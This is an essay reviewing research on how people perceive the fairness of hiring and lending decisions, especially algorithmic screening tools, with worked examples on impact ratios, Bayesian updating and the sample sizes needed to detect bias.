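Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied what makes decisions in workplaces and courts seem fair. Jerald Greenberg named this field "organizational justice" in 1987. Colquitt reports in *Organizational Justice* (2012) that people judge both whether a decision was fair and whether it was good for them, and that hundreds of studies have found a difference between the two judgments.

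### Outcomes, procedures and treatment

Early researchers looked only at outcomes. In equity theory, which J. Stacy Adams set out in 1965, people compare what they get from a job with what they put into it, and then compare that ratio with somebody else's. An outcome seems fair if:

own outcomes ÷ own inputs = the other person's outcomes ÷ the other person's inputs

Suppose one call-centre worker earns $600 for 30 hours and another earns $900 for 45. Both get $20 an hour, so neither should feel cheated if hours are the only input they count. If the second worker had earned the $900 in 30 hours, the first would have reason to feel cheated.

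Gerald Leventhal and Morton Deutsch argued in the 1970s that equity is one of several rules for dividing things. Equal shares can seem fairer when people want a group to get on well, and shares based on need can seem fairer when they care about someone's welfare.

Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues (2001), in *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities, and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice*, repeat the criticism that equity theory covers only outcomes, usually material ones, and ignores how they were decided. Applicants also have trouble comparing themselves with others, because they rarely know who else applied, how good the others were or who got an interview.

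In 1975 John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued from their study of legal disputes that the parties judge the courtroom procedure as well as the verdict. *Aircraft Noise Distribution as a Fairness Dilemma*, a review of justice research, describes their distinction between process control and decision control. Process control is the chance to put one's case to whoever decides, and decision control is power over the decision itself. Thibaut and Walker thought that process control made a procedure seem fair. In 1980 Leventhal added rules that decision-makers should be consistent, suppress bias, use accurate information, correct mistakes and act ethically.

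In a 1986 study of recruitment, Robert Bies and Joseph Moag noticed that applicants also judge how people treat them during the process. Greenberg later divided this treatment into respect and explanation, bringing the number of kinds of justice to four.

| Kind of justice | What people judge | What makes it seem fair | A question about the call-centre tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive | The outcome | Equity, equality or need, depending on the goal | Did equally capable applicants get the same recommendation? |
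| Procedural | The way of deciding | A voice, consistency, lack of bias, accuracy, correctability, ethical conduct | Can a rejected applicant get a mistake corrected? |
| Interpersonal | Personal treatment | Respect and propriety | Is the rejection message polite? |
| Informational | The explanation | Truthfulness and adequate reasons | Does the employer give the real reason? |

In 2001 Colquitt turned the four kinds into questionnaire scales, which researchers still use. In two separate samples, a statistical model with four kinds of justice fitted people's answers better than models with one, two or three. But in later studies the ratings were strongly related, with correlations typically in the 0.50s between distributive and procedural justice and in the 0.60s between procedural and informational justice. Organisations that are fair in one way may also be fair in the others, or a good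 impression of one kind of justice may raise people's ratings of the rest. The scales record only what respondents think, so they can't separate these possibilities.

### What job applicants look for

In 1993, Stephen Gilliland proposed ten procedural rules for hiring, which *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) lists in its review of earlier work. Under four of them, the selection method should relate to the job, let applicants show what they can do, work the same way for everyone and leave room for reconsideration. Three more call for feedback, information about how selection works, and honesty. The last three concern the manner of the person running the process, two-way communication, and whether the questions are proper.

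A screening tool can break several of these rules without making an error. Someone who gets a rejection two minutes after applying may feel that she had no opportunity to perform, even if the software scored every word she wrote. A recorded interview with no interviewer doesn't allow two-way communication.

An employer could also follow all of Gilliland's rules, including giving everyone the same job-related test, marking it consistently, explaining the results and listening to appeals, and still have an impact ratio of 0.75, the same as the call-centre tool's. Another employer might have a ratio of 0.97 and send curt rejections with no reasons. Applicants who went by Gilliland's rules would think the first employer fairer. They would be right about their own treatment, but they could infer little from the rules about how men and women fared.

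### When a fair process makes the outcome seem fair

People tend to view a result more favorably when they think the procedure behind it is fair, which psychologists call the fair process effect. *Aircraft Noise Distribution as a Fairness Dilemma* describes a version in which people who have a voice in how something is shared out see the outcome as fairer, whatever share they get.

Folger and Konovsky (1989), in *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to Pay Raise Decisions*, surveyed 217 employees about their pay rises. Employees' satisfaction with their pay was more closely linked to how fair they thought the outcome was, but their trust in their supervisor and commitment to the organisation were more closely linked to how fair they thought the procedure was. If the same holds in hiring, an employer's appeals process could affect applicants' trust more than its shortlist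 does. But the survey can't show that views of the procedure caused the trust, because employees who already trusted their supervisor may have judged the procedure generously.

In an experiment about court cases by Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023), participants who experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling than those who experienced an unfair one. The effect was weaker, and not statistically significant, among participants who largely attributed the outcome of their case to external causes.

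The effect of the procedure depends on the outcome, and vice versa, so Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) argue in *An Integrative Framework* against studying either in isolation. In three studies by Bianchi, Brockner and Van den Bos, people who already trusted an authority reacted especially badly only when both the procedure and the outcome were poor, while people who distrusted it reacted especially well only when both were good. An employer with a good reputation may therefore be forgiven for either a bad process or a bad result, while a distrusted one has to get both right.

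The two main explanations for why people care about procedure have different implications for calibration. Thibaut and Walker gave an instrumental explanation, in which a say in the process helps people get good outcomes over the long run. If that is correct, a fair procedure is some evidence of fair results. In Allan Lind and Tom Tyler's relational model, people want to belong to groups, and neutral, respectful treatment shows them that they are valued members. Colquitt notes that this can explain why fair treatment improves people's reactions even when it gives them no more control over outcomes. In that case, the improvement may be unrelated to how fair the results are.

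### Using fairness to judge trustworthiness

Lind and Kees van den Bos's fairness heuristic theory explains how people come to rely on procedure. A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Cropanzano and colleagues describe a sequence of stages, which a call-centre applicant might go through as follows.

A job applicant faces what Lind calls the fundamental social dilemma. By applying, she could gain a job and a place in a group, but she also gives her time and personal details to an employer that might exploit or exclude her. She usually can't find out whether the employer is trustworthy, so she relies on whatever she can learn about its fairness instead.

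Next she quickly forms a general impression of fairness. She could base it on information about outcomes, procedures, respect or explanations, but procedure often dominates because she encounters the application process before she gets a result, and she may never learn how others did. Cropanzano and colleagues report that Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997), in *How do I judge my outcome when I do not know the outcome of others?*, found that people rely more on the procedure when they lack information about other people's outcomes.

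An applicant's first impression of an employer's fairness guides what she does and how she interprets later events. If she has decided that the employer is fair, she may read an unexplained rejection as an honest judgment of her abilities. Early information influences her more than later information, so her first impression may persist. In Lee and See's terms, her trust would then have low temporal specificity.

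The shortcut works well as long as employers with good procedures also tend to have fair results. Suppose 50 of 100 employers have even results for men and women, and the other 50 have uneven ones. Forty of the even employers offer appeals, but only ten of the uneven ones do. An applicant who trusts employers with appeals and distrusts the rest will judge 80 of the 100 correctly.

Now suppose the other 40 uneven employers also start offering appeals, because applicants like them, but don't change their tools. The applicant will correctly trust the 40 even employers that offer appeals, but she will also trust all 50 uneven ones and distrust the ten even employers without appeals. She will be right about only 40 of the 100 employers, which is worse than tossing a coin. Her rule hasn't changed, and each appeals process may be genuine, but offering appeals no longer indicates that an employer's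 results are even.

Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, found a similar shortcut in reactions to AI. In six experiments with 2,794 participants, people who received an unfavourable decision saw an AI as fairer than a human and reacted less negatively to it, partly because they thought of AI as unemotional. A lack of emotion may protect a decision from a manager's grudge, but software trained on past decisions can still reproduce an old bias. When Choi and Chao reminded participants that AI can be biased, the AI's advantage in perceived fairness shrank. People can evidently rely less on this shortcut, but they can't learn from a general reminder whether a particular tool is biased.

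### Looking fair and being fair

*Looking Fair vs. Being Fair* (Greenberg, 1990) is about how managers handle impressions of justice. To be fair, managers have to change how decisions turn out or how people make them, but if they only want to look fair, they can work on what employees see and hear. The two aims often coincide, since a reliable way to look fair is to be fair and let people see it. But they can also conflict. Employees may think a fair employer is arbitrary because it explains nothing, or think a biased one is considerate because it writes kind letters.

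Employers have practical reasons to care whether their decisions seem fair. People who believe they were treated unfairly may complain, leave or warn others off, whether or not they are right. An employer can want both to treat applicants well and to avoid this trouble, but if it has little money, it is likely to send applicants a considerate letter before it retrains its hiring tool, because the letter costs less.

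Advice based on justice research can help an employer be fair or only appear fair. Colquitt writes that the four kinds of justice give managers four strategies for improving perceptions of fairness. An employer could follow the procedural strategy by setting up an appeals process, whether or not it ever overturns a bad decision. Applicants who never appeal will see the same page about appeals in either case.

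*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) describes how an explanation might also make a decision seem fairer. Giving reasons, which is a matter of informational justice, helps people assess the procedure, and a good opinion of the procedure makes the outcome seem fairer. This is a sensible way to judge fairness if the reasons are accurate and people understand them. But Binns and colleagues warn that a style of explanation could artificially inflate people's sense of justice by exploiting cognitive biases.

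### Personal outcomes and group bias

Fairness ratings can also depend on whether the decision favored the respondent. Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters compared with bias against groups. They recruited 590 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept 579 after an attention check. They told participants that the site was trying out an algorithm to decide who earns a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work, so the workers had a stake in the outcome.

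Each participant read how the organisation had developed the algorithm and saw a table of its error rates. In the unbiased version, every group's error rate was between 6.2% and 6.5%. In the biased version, the rate was 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and ranged from 0.7% for white workers to 14.1% for those in the "other" racial category. Participants had to answer questions about the description correctly before continuing. They then said whether they expected to pass, submitted their worker ID and learned their result, which was in fact random. Finally, they answered six questions about fairness on a scale from 1 to 7.

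Participants who failed rated the algorithm 1.03 points less fair than those who passed, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.25. Those who saw the biased table rated it 0.40 points less fair than those who saw the unbiased one, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.62. For someone who had expected to pass, the regression of Wang and colleagues predicts these ratings:

| | Similar error rates | Unequal error rates |
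|---|---|---|
| Told they passed | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Told they failed | 3.9 | 3.5 |

A worker who passed a biased algorithm would typically rate it fairer than one who failed an unbiased algorithm. Self-interest is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one. Someone who knows she does good work can infer from failing that the algorithm may have misjudged her. Two of the six questions, on whether the process would lead to great hiring decisions and whether it would make mistakes, are partly about accuracy. Still, even participants who had expected to fail gave lower ratings when they did. One result is also very weak evidence about an algorithm, whereas the table summarised how it treated whole groups.

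The comparison between 1.03 and 0.40 is limited because Wang and colleagues tried only one biased table, and a more extreme one might have had a larger effect. They also didn't say whether the errors helped or hurt the groups that had more of them. Their statistical model may also have understated the effect of bias. It adjusted for whether participants expected to pass, but participants stated that expectation after seeing the table. Where the table changed their expectation, the adjustment removed part of the table's effect. For example, one woman over 54 wrote that the described process put her at two disadvantages, and according to Wang and colleagues she expected to fail for that reason.

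Descriptions of the development process had almost no effect on average, together explaining less than 1% of the variation in ratings. It made no clear difference whether the organisation published details of the algorithm, whether experts wrote its rules or it learned from data, or whether staff reviewed its decisions. Perhaps participants didn't believe these descriptions or couldn't see their relevance.

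Some descriptions changed how participants reacted to bias. The penalty for the biased table was about a point larger when an outside company had built the algorithm than when the organisation's own staff had. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may assume an internal team has good reasons for uneven error rates. The penalty was also about half a point larger when the organisation published details of its algorithm. If that result is sound, openness made people more sensitive to a real difference in fairness rather than simply reassuring them. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers tested ten such combinations and this one only just reached statistical significance.

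Passing or failing affected women's fairness ratings more than men's, and barely affected the ratings of participants with more than a bachelor's degree. Wang and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses feedback to evaluate an algorithm's fairness must allow for this bias. An employer that surveyed only successful applicants would get inflated ratings, and even the ratings from a survey of all applicants would depend partly on how many had been rejected.

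### Explanations, oversight and appeals

To reduce the influence of personal results, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to judge a decision about somebody else. A fictional character called Kim applied online for a bank loan, and an algorithm turned Kim down. The researchers, who registered their hypotheses in advance, varied four things:

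- Explanation: participants saw only what information the bank had requested, or also saw how much each item counted and what would have got the loan approved.
- Oversight: the process was fully automatic, or a bank employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence.
- Appeals: Kim had no appeal, could object and send more information to the same system, or could ask a new human reviewer to decide afresh.
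- Stakes: the loan was for a house or for a holiday.

Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness and accounted for about 22% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Appeals raised ratings of procedural fairness, for which the corresponding figure was about 14%. The two types of appeal did not differ significantly. Human oversight made no detectable difference to procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. The stakes didn't change these results. Ratings of overall fairness followed procedural fairness more closely than informational fairness. A one-point difference in procedural fairness went with a 0.87-point difference in overall fairness, compared with 0.27 points for informational fairness.

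The result for oversight is surprising, because 75 participants wrote that they wanted more human involvement. Some of them had a version that already included an employee, but an employee who looks only at doubtful cases may not be what they had in mind. Other participants valued the speed and consistency of a process without people. Appeals also did less than their overall effect suggests. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants' ratings of Kim's voice in the process averaged −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the chance to object and −0.65 with a new reviewer. Participants readily agreed that Kim could get a mistake corrected, but on balance they still didn't think Kim had a say.

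These changes in perception were partly justified. An appeal makes a process easier to correct, so participants who rated it higher on that point were responding to a real difference. But the experiment didn't vary how evenly the bank treated different groups, and participants had no figures to judge this by. The study therefore can't show whether anyone who concluded from the appeals process that the bank's lending was unbiased was right.

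Such designs are common in a young and uneven field. In *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) screened 2,566 publications and found 39 empirical studies, with more than 25,000 observations in total. Eleven studies concerned criminal justice and seven concerned decisions about work, especially hiring. Twenty-three took place only in the United States, and nearly all the data came from Western democracies. The findings may therefore tell us little about what applicants in India or Brazil consider fair.

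The studies don't always measure the same thing. Social scientists usually take procedural fairness to include consistency and the chance to reverse a decision, but some computer scientists use the term only for which data an algorithm uses. Starke and colleagues describe interpersonal fairness as respecting privacy and not using protected data, whereas Greenberg used the term for polite and proper treatment. The same tool could therefore score well on "interpersonal fairness" in one study and badly in another.

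### Is the perception correct?

Researchers on justice and researchers on automation would ask different questions about the same result. If the call-centre employer added an appeals process and applicants' average fairness rating rose from 3.5 to 4.5, a justice researcher would ask why it rose and whether applicants now accepted rejections more readily. An automation researcher would ask whether the tool's results justified the higher rating.

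According to Colquitt, most justice studies treat perceived fairness as a cause, for example of commitment or job performance, and researchers should do more to identify what produces it. Another review, *Riding the Fifth Wave*, collects work that treats it as a result. Neither approach requires researchers to check respondents' opinions against the facts. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* makes a similar distinction in law. Lawyers ask whether a procedure meets the standards in statutes and case law, while social psychologists ask how well it matches people's own ideas of justice.

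Justice researchers know that perceptions can be mistaken. Cropanzano and colleagues warn that people who use fairness as a shortcut risk being misled. They also describe experiments in which people who received the same outcome felt differently about it depending on whether they knew that another procedure would have served them better. An applicant who doesn't know that a different test would have put her on the shortlist has less reason to feel wronged than one who does, even though both have lost the same opportunity.

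There is nevertheless a good case for valuing perceived fairness in itself. An employer that humiliates an applicant in a rejection message has wronged her even if it selects all groups at the same rate, and her experience is part of the wrong. Perceptions also affect whether institutions work. In *Social Psychology of Procedural Justice*, Lind and Tyler conclude that judgments of procedural fairness strongly affect whether people obey authorities and accept laws. People who think a hiring process is rigged may not apply, even if its results are equal across groups.

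Lindermayr and colleagues argue that a system is fair only if its formal fairness can be verified and the people subject to its decisions judge it to be fair. By this standard, a tool that satisfies auditors would still not count as fair if applicants found the way it treats them unacceptable.

Applicants may fail to use this veto because they don't know what is happening to them or have come to expect it. Cropanzano and colleagues cite research in which people accepted a disadvantage to their own group when they saw the situation as legitimate or stable. Such acceptance would count in a tool's favour under the second condition. Lindermayr and colleagues partly answer this objection by asking for judgments that are informed and well calibrated, which raises the automation researcher's question again.

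How much weight a perception of fairness deserves depends on what it is about. An applicant is an excellent judge of whether a recruiter was polite, and a reasonably good judge of whether she understood the reasons for her rejection. She can't judge from her own experience whether women passed the screening as often as men. The fair process effect is risky for her because the treatment she observed can make her confident about parts of the process she didn't see.

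## Whether trust follows real differences in fairness

*A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021) reports a pilot experiment in which 58 people were given different amounts of information about why an algorithm had turned down a loan applicant. People who saw only the applicant's details rated the system's trustworthiness at 2.92 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.83 among those who also saw how much each detail mattered and what would have got the loan approved. The experiment didn't vary how fair the algorithm was, so we can't tell from it whether that rise was a good thing.

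Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021), in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, proposed a stricter standard: an explanation should make people see a system as fairer if and only if the system is fair. Suppose people who get no explanation rate both a fair tool and an unfair one at 4 out of 7. An explanation that moves the ratings to 5 for the fair tool and 3 for the unfair one meets the standard. One that moves them to 5.5 and 4.5 doesn't, because it also makes the unfair tool seem fairer. Schoeffer and Kuehl's main planned test is whether the fair system gets significantly higher ratings than the unfair one, and either explanation could produce that result. Telling the two explanations apart requires a comparison with people who saw no explanation, which Schoeffer and Kuehl also plan to make.

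Their proposed experiment, which they had not yet run, again concerns loans. Half the participants would judge a system that approves men and women at equal rates, and half a system that decides wholly or mostly by gender. Each participant would see one of four explanations:

- how much each detail about the applicant counted
- what would have changed the decision
- the most similar past case
- statistics on people like the applicant

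The most similar past case comes from the training data, so it would be the same for both systems and could not help even a careful participant tell them apart. Schoeffer and Kuehl would also check that participants object to the kind of unfairness being tested, since someone who doesn't mind unequal approval rates has no reason to rate a system lower for them. However, a system that decides by gender alone is an extreme case, and people might spot it easily but still miss an impact ratio of 0.75.

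The standard is about perceived fairness, not trust. In the pilot with 58 people, ratings of procedural fairness and trustworthiness were closely related, with a correlation of 0.78. But the same people gave both ratings, which tends to strengthen the correlation, so it is safer to measure trust as well.

### When people see the figures

Zhou, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Relations Between Perception of Fairness and Trust in Algorithmic Decision Making*, applied something close to the fairness test to hiring. They asked 20 people, mainly university students, to act as recruiters with the help of a simulated shortlisting system. Each person completed 22 tasks in random order. The system's accuracy was supposed to stay constant, but the gap between the shares of men and women it shortlisted ranged from 0 to 100 percentage points. These are some of the tasks, with the impact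 ratio added:

| Gap (percentage points) | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 0.63 |
| 70 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 0.00 |

After each task, participants rated how fairly the system treated women and men, and answered six questions about trust. Zhou and colleagues don't describe exactly what appeared on the screen, but participants apparently saw the shortlisting figures for each task and had to decide for themselves how fair the figures were.

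Ratings of fairness and trust both fell as the gap widened, so on average these participants' trust followed actual fairness. But their trust did not differ significantly between gaps of 0, 10, 20 and 30 points, which in the tasks above range from perfect equality to well below the four-fifths threshold. This suggests that they were insensitive to moderate gaps, but each task had few applicants. The difference between three men out of five and four women out of five is one person, which is little reason to distrust a system. An experiment with hundreds of applicants per task could show whether people ignore moderate gaps or whether these participants were only allowing for small numbers.

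The results also don't show how far trust fell, because Zhou and colleagues rescaled each participant's ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. Someone whose trust ranged only from 3.0 to 3.5 on the five-point scale would look just as responsive as someone who used the whole scale. The main statistical test treated the 440 ratings as if each came from a different person, the same weakness as in the survey by Tong and colleagues. Participants also saw 22 shortlists in a row that differed mainly in how many men and women were on them. A recruiter with one tool has nothing to compare it with and no hint to look at gender.

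Zhou and colleagues suggest that designers could increase trust by showing users high levels of fairness. To meet the if-and-only-if standard, a display would have to show low levels just as plainly.

People who see such figures may also care more about some gaps than others. In experiments described in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), participants chose between a fairer model and a less fair one, and women chose the fairer model more often than men did. When the less fair model disadvantaged their own gender, participants tended to prefer the fairer one if it offered at least the same return. They were less inclined to prefer the fairer model when the less fair one benefited their own gender. The same gap can therefore lower one person's willingness to use a model more than another's, even if both fully understand the gap.

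### Relying on a fairer model

In *Trust in Fair Algorithms*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues studied whether people act on differences in fairness. In December 2023, 103 participants estimated how likely it was that each of ten anonymous people from US census data had a job. Better estimates gave them a better chance of a bonus. They first made an estimate alone, then saw a model's prediction and could revise their estimate. Half the conditions used a fair model and half an unfair one. A chart of the model's accuracy for men and women showed participants which kind they had, so they did not need to detect the difference themselves.

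Cerrato and colleagues measured reliance by the "weight of advice", or how far a participant moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |revised estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

They capped the result at 1. If a participant first says 40, sees a prediction of 80 and changes her answer to 60, the weight is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5.

The average weight was 0.52 for the fair model and 0.48 for the unfair one. Participants then learned each person's gender and could revise their estimates again. This time the weight was lower for the fair model, at 0.41 compared with 0.45. Neither difference is significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.061 and p = 0.052), and fairness had no significant effect on reliance in a regression. Cerrato and colleagues call the findings provisional and planned a much larger experiment. In September 2026, Lindermayr and colleagues,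 including Cerrato, still cited only this pilot.

Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the unfair model was also slightly better at the task:

| | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|---|
| Fair model | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| Unfair model | 82.0% | 79.2% |

The unfair model was more accurate for men and no less accurate for women, so a participant who wanted the bonus had some reason to follow it more closely, especially once she knew she was judging a man. She might have thought it unfair and relied on it anyway. An experiment meant to isolate fairness has to make the fair and unfair models equally useful for participants' goals, or measure trust in their fairness separately.

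*On Human Factors in Machine Fairness* (Wömmel, 2025) reports from online hiring experiments that attempts to make a recommendation tool fairer can backfire, because people become less willing to adopt it and then discriminate in their own decisions. This drop in reliance doesn't by itself show that people thought the fairer tool was less fair.

### When people have to detect unfairness

Many fairness displays contain no figures by group, so people have to work out from an explanation whether anything is wrong. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested this with bail decisions. They trained two versions of a model on the COMPAS data from Broward County to predict reoffending from defendants' race, age, charge and criminal record. The first version learned from the raw data and treated being African American as a sign of higher risk. The second learned from data processed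 to reduce racial bias, which almost eliminated the effect of race. Both versions were about equally accurate, at 67.1% and 67.6%.

Each of 160 participants saw only one version of the software, without learning how fair it was. For each of six defendants, they read a description, made their own prediction, saw the software's prediction with an explanation, and rated how fairly the software had reached it. Participants gave lower ratings to the version trained on raw data and to predictions that would have changed if the defendant had been of the other race. So people can detect unfairness without being told about it.

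Some participants read about the model in general, such as how much weight it gave to each factor. Others read about the individual decision and, for some defendants, learned that a different race would have reversed it. Explanations of individual decisions did more than general ones to expose the predictions that depended on race. General explanations made people who already trusted machine learning more confident.

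Three features of the experiment made unfairness easier to detect than it would be in hiring. First, the explanations could mention race because the model used it. A screening tool that never receives applicants' sex can't produce an explanation saying that a man with the same record would have passed, even if it marks women down for career breaks. Second, Dodge and colleagues deliberately showed each participant two defendants whose predictions had depended on race in the raw-data version. Only 23 of the 1,056 cases in the test data were like this, so someone shown six at random would have about a one in eight chance of seeing at least one. Third, participants were looking for unfairness because the researchers asked about it after every case.

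Noticing was also not enough to lower fairness ratings. About a third of participants considered race a fair or neutral factor, and they did not rate the raw-data version as less fair. Their judgments may have been consistent with their own standards, which is why Schoeffer and Kuehl want to establish what participants object to before counting a high rating as a mistake.

More information can make people worse at noticing unfairness. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which all participants judged an unfair model. The group given the least information about the model rated its fairness across race 3.9 on average, and 12 of its 28 members noticed problems with race or gender in the predictions. The two groups given more information both gave average ratings of 4.8 and reported fewer problems. Only three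 participants in the experiment showed even a partial understanding of which information mattered most to the model. Lindermayr and colleagues expect people to judge a system's fairness mainly against their own idea of how it works, which may be incomplete or wrong. If so, a long explanation could make people feel they understand a model without correcting that idea.

Professional experience may not make people more likely to follow a fair system than a discriminatory one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that human resources and banking professionals followed both equally often.

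### How operators learn to trust a pump

People might still learn from experience which tools to trust, as operators do in factories. In Muir and Moray's experiments, participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and could leave a pump on automatic or control it by hand. The researchers varied the automatic pump's accuracy. Participants trusted the pump less when it showed signs of incompetence, even when its errors did not harm the plant's overall output, and the less they trusted it, the less they used it. Their distrust did not spread to an independent component of the same plant.

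John Lee and Neville Moray used a similar simulated plant in 1992 to follow operators' trust over time. Trust fell when they introduced a fault in a pump, then recovered gradually over later runs. It depended on how the plant was performing, whether there was a fault, and how much the operator had trusted the plant before.

These operators had excellent evidence of how well the pump worked. Suppose an operator sets a pump to 50 litres a minute and the gauge shows 43. She knows the correct figure, sees the error within seconds, and can watch the gauge return to 50 after a repair. A recruiter who sees that an applicant has scored 64 doesn't know what the score ought to be, and no single score can reveal a gap between men and women. She wouldn't see a repair either, because if the vendor raised the call-centre tool's impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.95, each score would look much as it did before.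 If she had already learned to distrust the tool, using it would give her no reason to trust it again.

*Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026) similarly argues that users of AI products often can't verify a system's quality before or after they use it, and that the system's complexity can hide qualities such as fairness.

### What one result can teach an applicant

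Suppose a tool recommends 40% of men, and a woman who applies thinks it equally likely that it recommends 40% of women or only 30%. She gets a rejection. The fair tool rejects 60% of women and the unfair one rejects 70%, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the tool is unfair should become:

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.6) = 0.54

One rejection should therefore move her from 50% to 54%, and one recommendation from 50% to 43%. A man who applies to the same tool learns nothing about its fairness from his own result, because both versions reject 60% of men. People may still infer a lot about fairness from their results. In Pfeuffer's experiment with 929 people, a favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness and trust.

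In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions*, Gemalmaz and Yin study people who deal with the same system many times. If the woman applied for ten jobs through the same tool and each result were independent, ten rejections would justify raising the probability that the tool is unfair from 50% to 82%. But she sends much the same CV each time, so the results are not independent. A weak CV, or one that the tool misreads, would explain ten rejections as well as it would explain one.

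### How many applicants it takes

A recruiter sees more results than an applicant does, but she needs a great many. Suppose the tool really does recommend 40% of men and 30% of women, which again gives an impact ratio of 0.75. A common target for a study is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that if the gap is real, the study has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, and if there is no gap, it has only a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. The number of applicants needed in each group is approximately:

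n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates and p̄ is their average. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.40 and 0.30, the expression in square brackets is about 1.887, so:

n = 1.887² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 356

The recruiter would need about 356 men and 356 women. If ten of each applied every week, that would take about 36 weeks, and she would have to record each applicant's sex and result. If the vendor retrained the tool halfway through, she would be averaging the results of two different tools.

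The number also depends heavily on how selective the tool is and how large the gap is:

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Applicants needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 45% | 0.75 | 173 |
| 40% and 30% | 0.75 | 356 |
| 4% and 3% | 0.75 | about 5,300 |
| 40% and 36% | 0.90 | about 2,310 |

For a popular job where only a few applicants in a hundred get through, a recruiter could work for years without enough results to detect a ratio of 0.75.

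### The applicants nobody sees again

Anyone who keeps count can see selection rates. Error rates are harder to see because they depend on who was qualified, and employers usually learn that only about the people they hire.

In the earlier example with 160 applicants from each group, the tool recommended 45 people from group B, of whom 36 were qualified. If the employer hired all 45, it could discover that 80% of them were good at the job, but it would learn nothing about the 115 it rejected. If 12 of those were qualified, the tool found 36 of the group's 48 qualified applicants, or 75%. If 44 were qualified, it found 36 of 80, or 45%. The employer could not tell which was true from the people it hired.

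An employer can test a hiring tool by interviewing some of the people it rejected, much as a pump operator who distrusts the automatic setting can switch it on for a minute and watch. If the employer chose 30 of group B's 115 rejected applicants at random and could judge their ability accurately, it would expect to find about three qualified people in the first case and 11 or 12 in the second. This would be a good check, but it takes time, and the interviewers' own judgments might be biased.

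### Pooling results

People can pool their experience with others'. Ten recruiters using the same tool, each with ten male and ten female applicants a week, could together collect results for 356 men and 356 women in under four weeks. A large employer may already have thousands of results in its database, and an analyst may need only an afternoon to assemble them into evidence that no individual can gather by watching the tool.

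The reply works well for employers, and for recruiters whose employers share the figures. Applicants can pool their results too, for instance on a website where people report whether they got through, but the people who report may not be typical. Suppose a tool is perfectly even and recommends 400 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. One applicant in ten posts a result, except that women who were rejected suspect bias and post twice as often. The website would then show:

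| | Recommended | Rejected | Apparent selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Women | 40 | 120 | 25% |

The tool treated men and women equally, but the apparent impact ratio is 0.63 and the difference is statistically significant. More posts would only make this false difference look more certain. The error could also go in the opposite direction if rejected women felt embarrassed and did not post.

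Applicants could avoid this problem by using the employer's complete records, but they depend on the employer to publish them. A table of pooled results is itself a fairness display. It can give applicants far better evidence than their own rejections do if the employer counts everyone and applicants have some reason to believe the figures.

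## Whether trust changes when only the presentation changes

In a presentation test, researchers keep a tool and its decisions the same and change only what people see. Lau, Stark and colleagues did this in *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), using a simulated job interview that always ended in rejection.

The analysis covered 215 people, 113 white and 102 Black, recruited in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research. Each participant imagined applying for a customer support job and spent about three minutes answering four spoken questions from an avatar, a lifelike computer-generated interviewer. The avatar was a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman, with the same background and voice settings each time. Each participant was randomly assigned an avatar that matched them in both race and sex, in only one of them, or in neither.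 The same avatar then told the participant in a recorded video that they hadn't got the job, regardless of their answers.

Participants rated their trust in the interviewer before they heard the decision. Matching made no detectable difference, and average trust was between 5.44 and 5.53 out of 7 in all four groups. The avatar's own race did make a small difference. Cognitive trust, which concerns competence and reliability, averaged 5.64 for Black avatars and 5.28 for white avatars. Participants were also more willing to do another AI interview after meeting a Black avatar.

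After the rejection, participants rated how fair the outcome was, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Avatar and participant | Fairness of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Matched in race and sex | 2.92 |
| Matched in race only | 2.62 |
| Matched in sex only | 2.64 |
| Matched in neither | 2.90 |

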